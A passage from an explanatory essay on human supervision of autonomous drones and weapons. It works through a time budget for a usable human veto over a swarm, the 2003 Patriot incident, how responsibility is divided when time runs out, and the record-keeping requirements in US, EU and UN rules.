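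Human Rights Watch cautioned in 2012 that very limited supervision doesn't make a weapon supervised. The same caution applies to any veto that people can't use in practice. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful control, and that such control requires users to understand how the system works. People without that control can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened.

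Supporters of limits can answer that a supervisor doesn't have to veto every decision separately, because one abort order can stop the whole swarm. Whether that works depends on how quickly the supervisor can discover that something is wrong.

### A time budget for the veto

A simple calculation can test whether a veto is usable. Let T be the number of seconds between the moment a decision appears on the display and the moment it becomes irreversible. The supervisor needs n seconds to notice, u to understand and d to decide, and the order takes l seconds to reach the drone. For a single decision, the time left over is:

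T − (n + u + d + l)

If several decisions appear together, the supervisor may notice them all at once but has to understand and judge them one by one. The number they can review in time is:

N = (T − n − l) / (u + d), rounded down

Dropping a first-aid kit, unlike tracking a ball, is irreversible. Imagine a screen that shows "Dropping kit in 30 seconds" beside a cancel button. If the supervisor takes three seconds to notice the message, five to understand it and two to decide, and the link adds one more, cancelling takes 11 seconds and leaves 19 to spare. These times are invented but fairly generous. If all four drones start a countdown together, and the supervisor notices them all at once but has to understand and decide on each in turn, the fourth cancellation arrives after 32 seconds, which is two seconds too late.

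With the same times and 20 simultaneous decisions, the veto covers the following share:

| Seconds before the act | Decisions reviewed in time | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 3 | 15% |
| 60 | 8 | 40% |
| 144 | 20 | 100% |

If the supervisor recognises 80% of the errors they examine and nothing indicates where to look first, the 30-second veto stops about 12% of all errors. Real supervisors may be slower. In the Australian experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average, even with the fuller display. If understanding and deciding together took that long, the supervisor could review one decision in 30 seconds and four in a minute.

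An abort order works better when the problem is obvious. If the whole swarm leaves its area, the supervisor needs to understand only one thing, and 11 seconds may be enough. If one wrong decision is hidden among 20, they have to check about half of them on average to find it, which takes about 78 seconds. An abort also cancels the decisions that were right. That matters little when the drones are dropping kits, but a commander under attack might hesitate to give the order.

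Requiring approval would remove the deadline for the veto, but with the usual risks of delay and of approval without looking.

Passing the time test is not enough either. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A minute is ample by the calculation above, but it helped little without the information or training to doubt the display.

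#### The same test for limits

People who set limits before launch usually have enough time to understand and decide. What they need to know is how long their information will remain true. Suppose a road is empty when a commander approves an area, and a civilian vehicle enters at random once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters within *t* minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/120)

That is 4% after five minutes and 22% after half an hour. The same permission may therefore be defensible for five minutes but not for thirty, so a time limit matters as much as a boundary on the map. The time limit might be longer over an empty stretch of sea than over a town.

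For a large, fast swarm, limits seem to be a more realistic form of control than a veto, provided that they expire before the information they are based on goes out of date. A veto is useful when few decisions arise at once and the supervisor has about a minute for each. Being able to cancel any one of 20 decisions does not give a supervisor control over all 20, because they may not have time to consider them all. The UN draft's requirement of "timely" deactivation would be easier to test if states had to specify how many seconds and how many simultaneous events they meant.

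### Who is responsible when time runs out?

Under the UN draft of December 2025, states and individuals are responsible at all times, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rules out blaming the swarm but doesn't settle which person is to blame. According to a UN transcript, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

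The time budget helps to divide responsibility. If the supervisor had time to review only three of 20 decisions, it would be unfair to blame them merely for failing to cancel the other 17. The people who chose the countdown, the size of the swarm and the number of staff made those reviews impossible. But a supervisor may share the blame if they knew this and launched anyway, or if they saw that the swarm was out of control and didn't abort. Their share also depends on whether they could have refused the task, or stopped it without being punished.

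Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives that person final authority over it, which makes sense for one person and one drone. If a waiver lets the same person command 20 drones, they are still responsible for an accident they may not have been able to prevent. The roles in Part 108 would at least extend responsibility to the organisation that planned the flights and set the staffing.

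### Which rules require reasons or records?

Part 107 doesn't require a drone to explain its decisions. It does require a report to the FAA within ten days of a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than minor damage to other people's property, according to the eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations. A drone that follows a ball for ten minutes and misses the hiker would not trigger a report. The FAA can also inspect records that its rules require people to keep.

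Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status belongs to the first of the three levels of transparency. The directive doesn't require the weapon to display its reasons for each decision. The AI Act goes further and requires the high-risk systems it covers in full to log events automatically and provide enough information for people to interpret their output, but it excludes purely military systems.

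The UN drafts would require more. The 2025 draft included understandable interfaces, training, measures against automation bias, and internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law. According to the ICRC's paper, the July 2026 draft added requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair's summary of the adopted report is less specific. It mentions a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Training before a mission might satisfy this without any explanation during the mission.

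To judge whether a supervisor could have acted, investigators would need a record of when each decision appeared on the screen, what else the screen showed, when the supervisor sent an order and when the drone received it. If they had only a log of the drone's reasons, they could not tell how long the supervisor had to read them, which might have been as little as four seconds.
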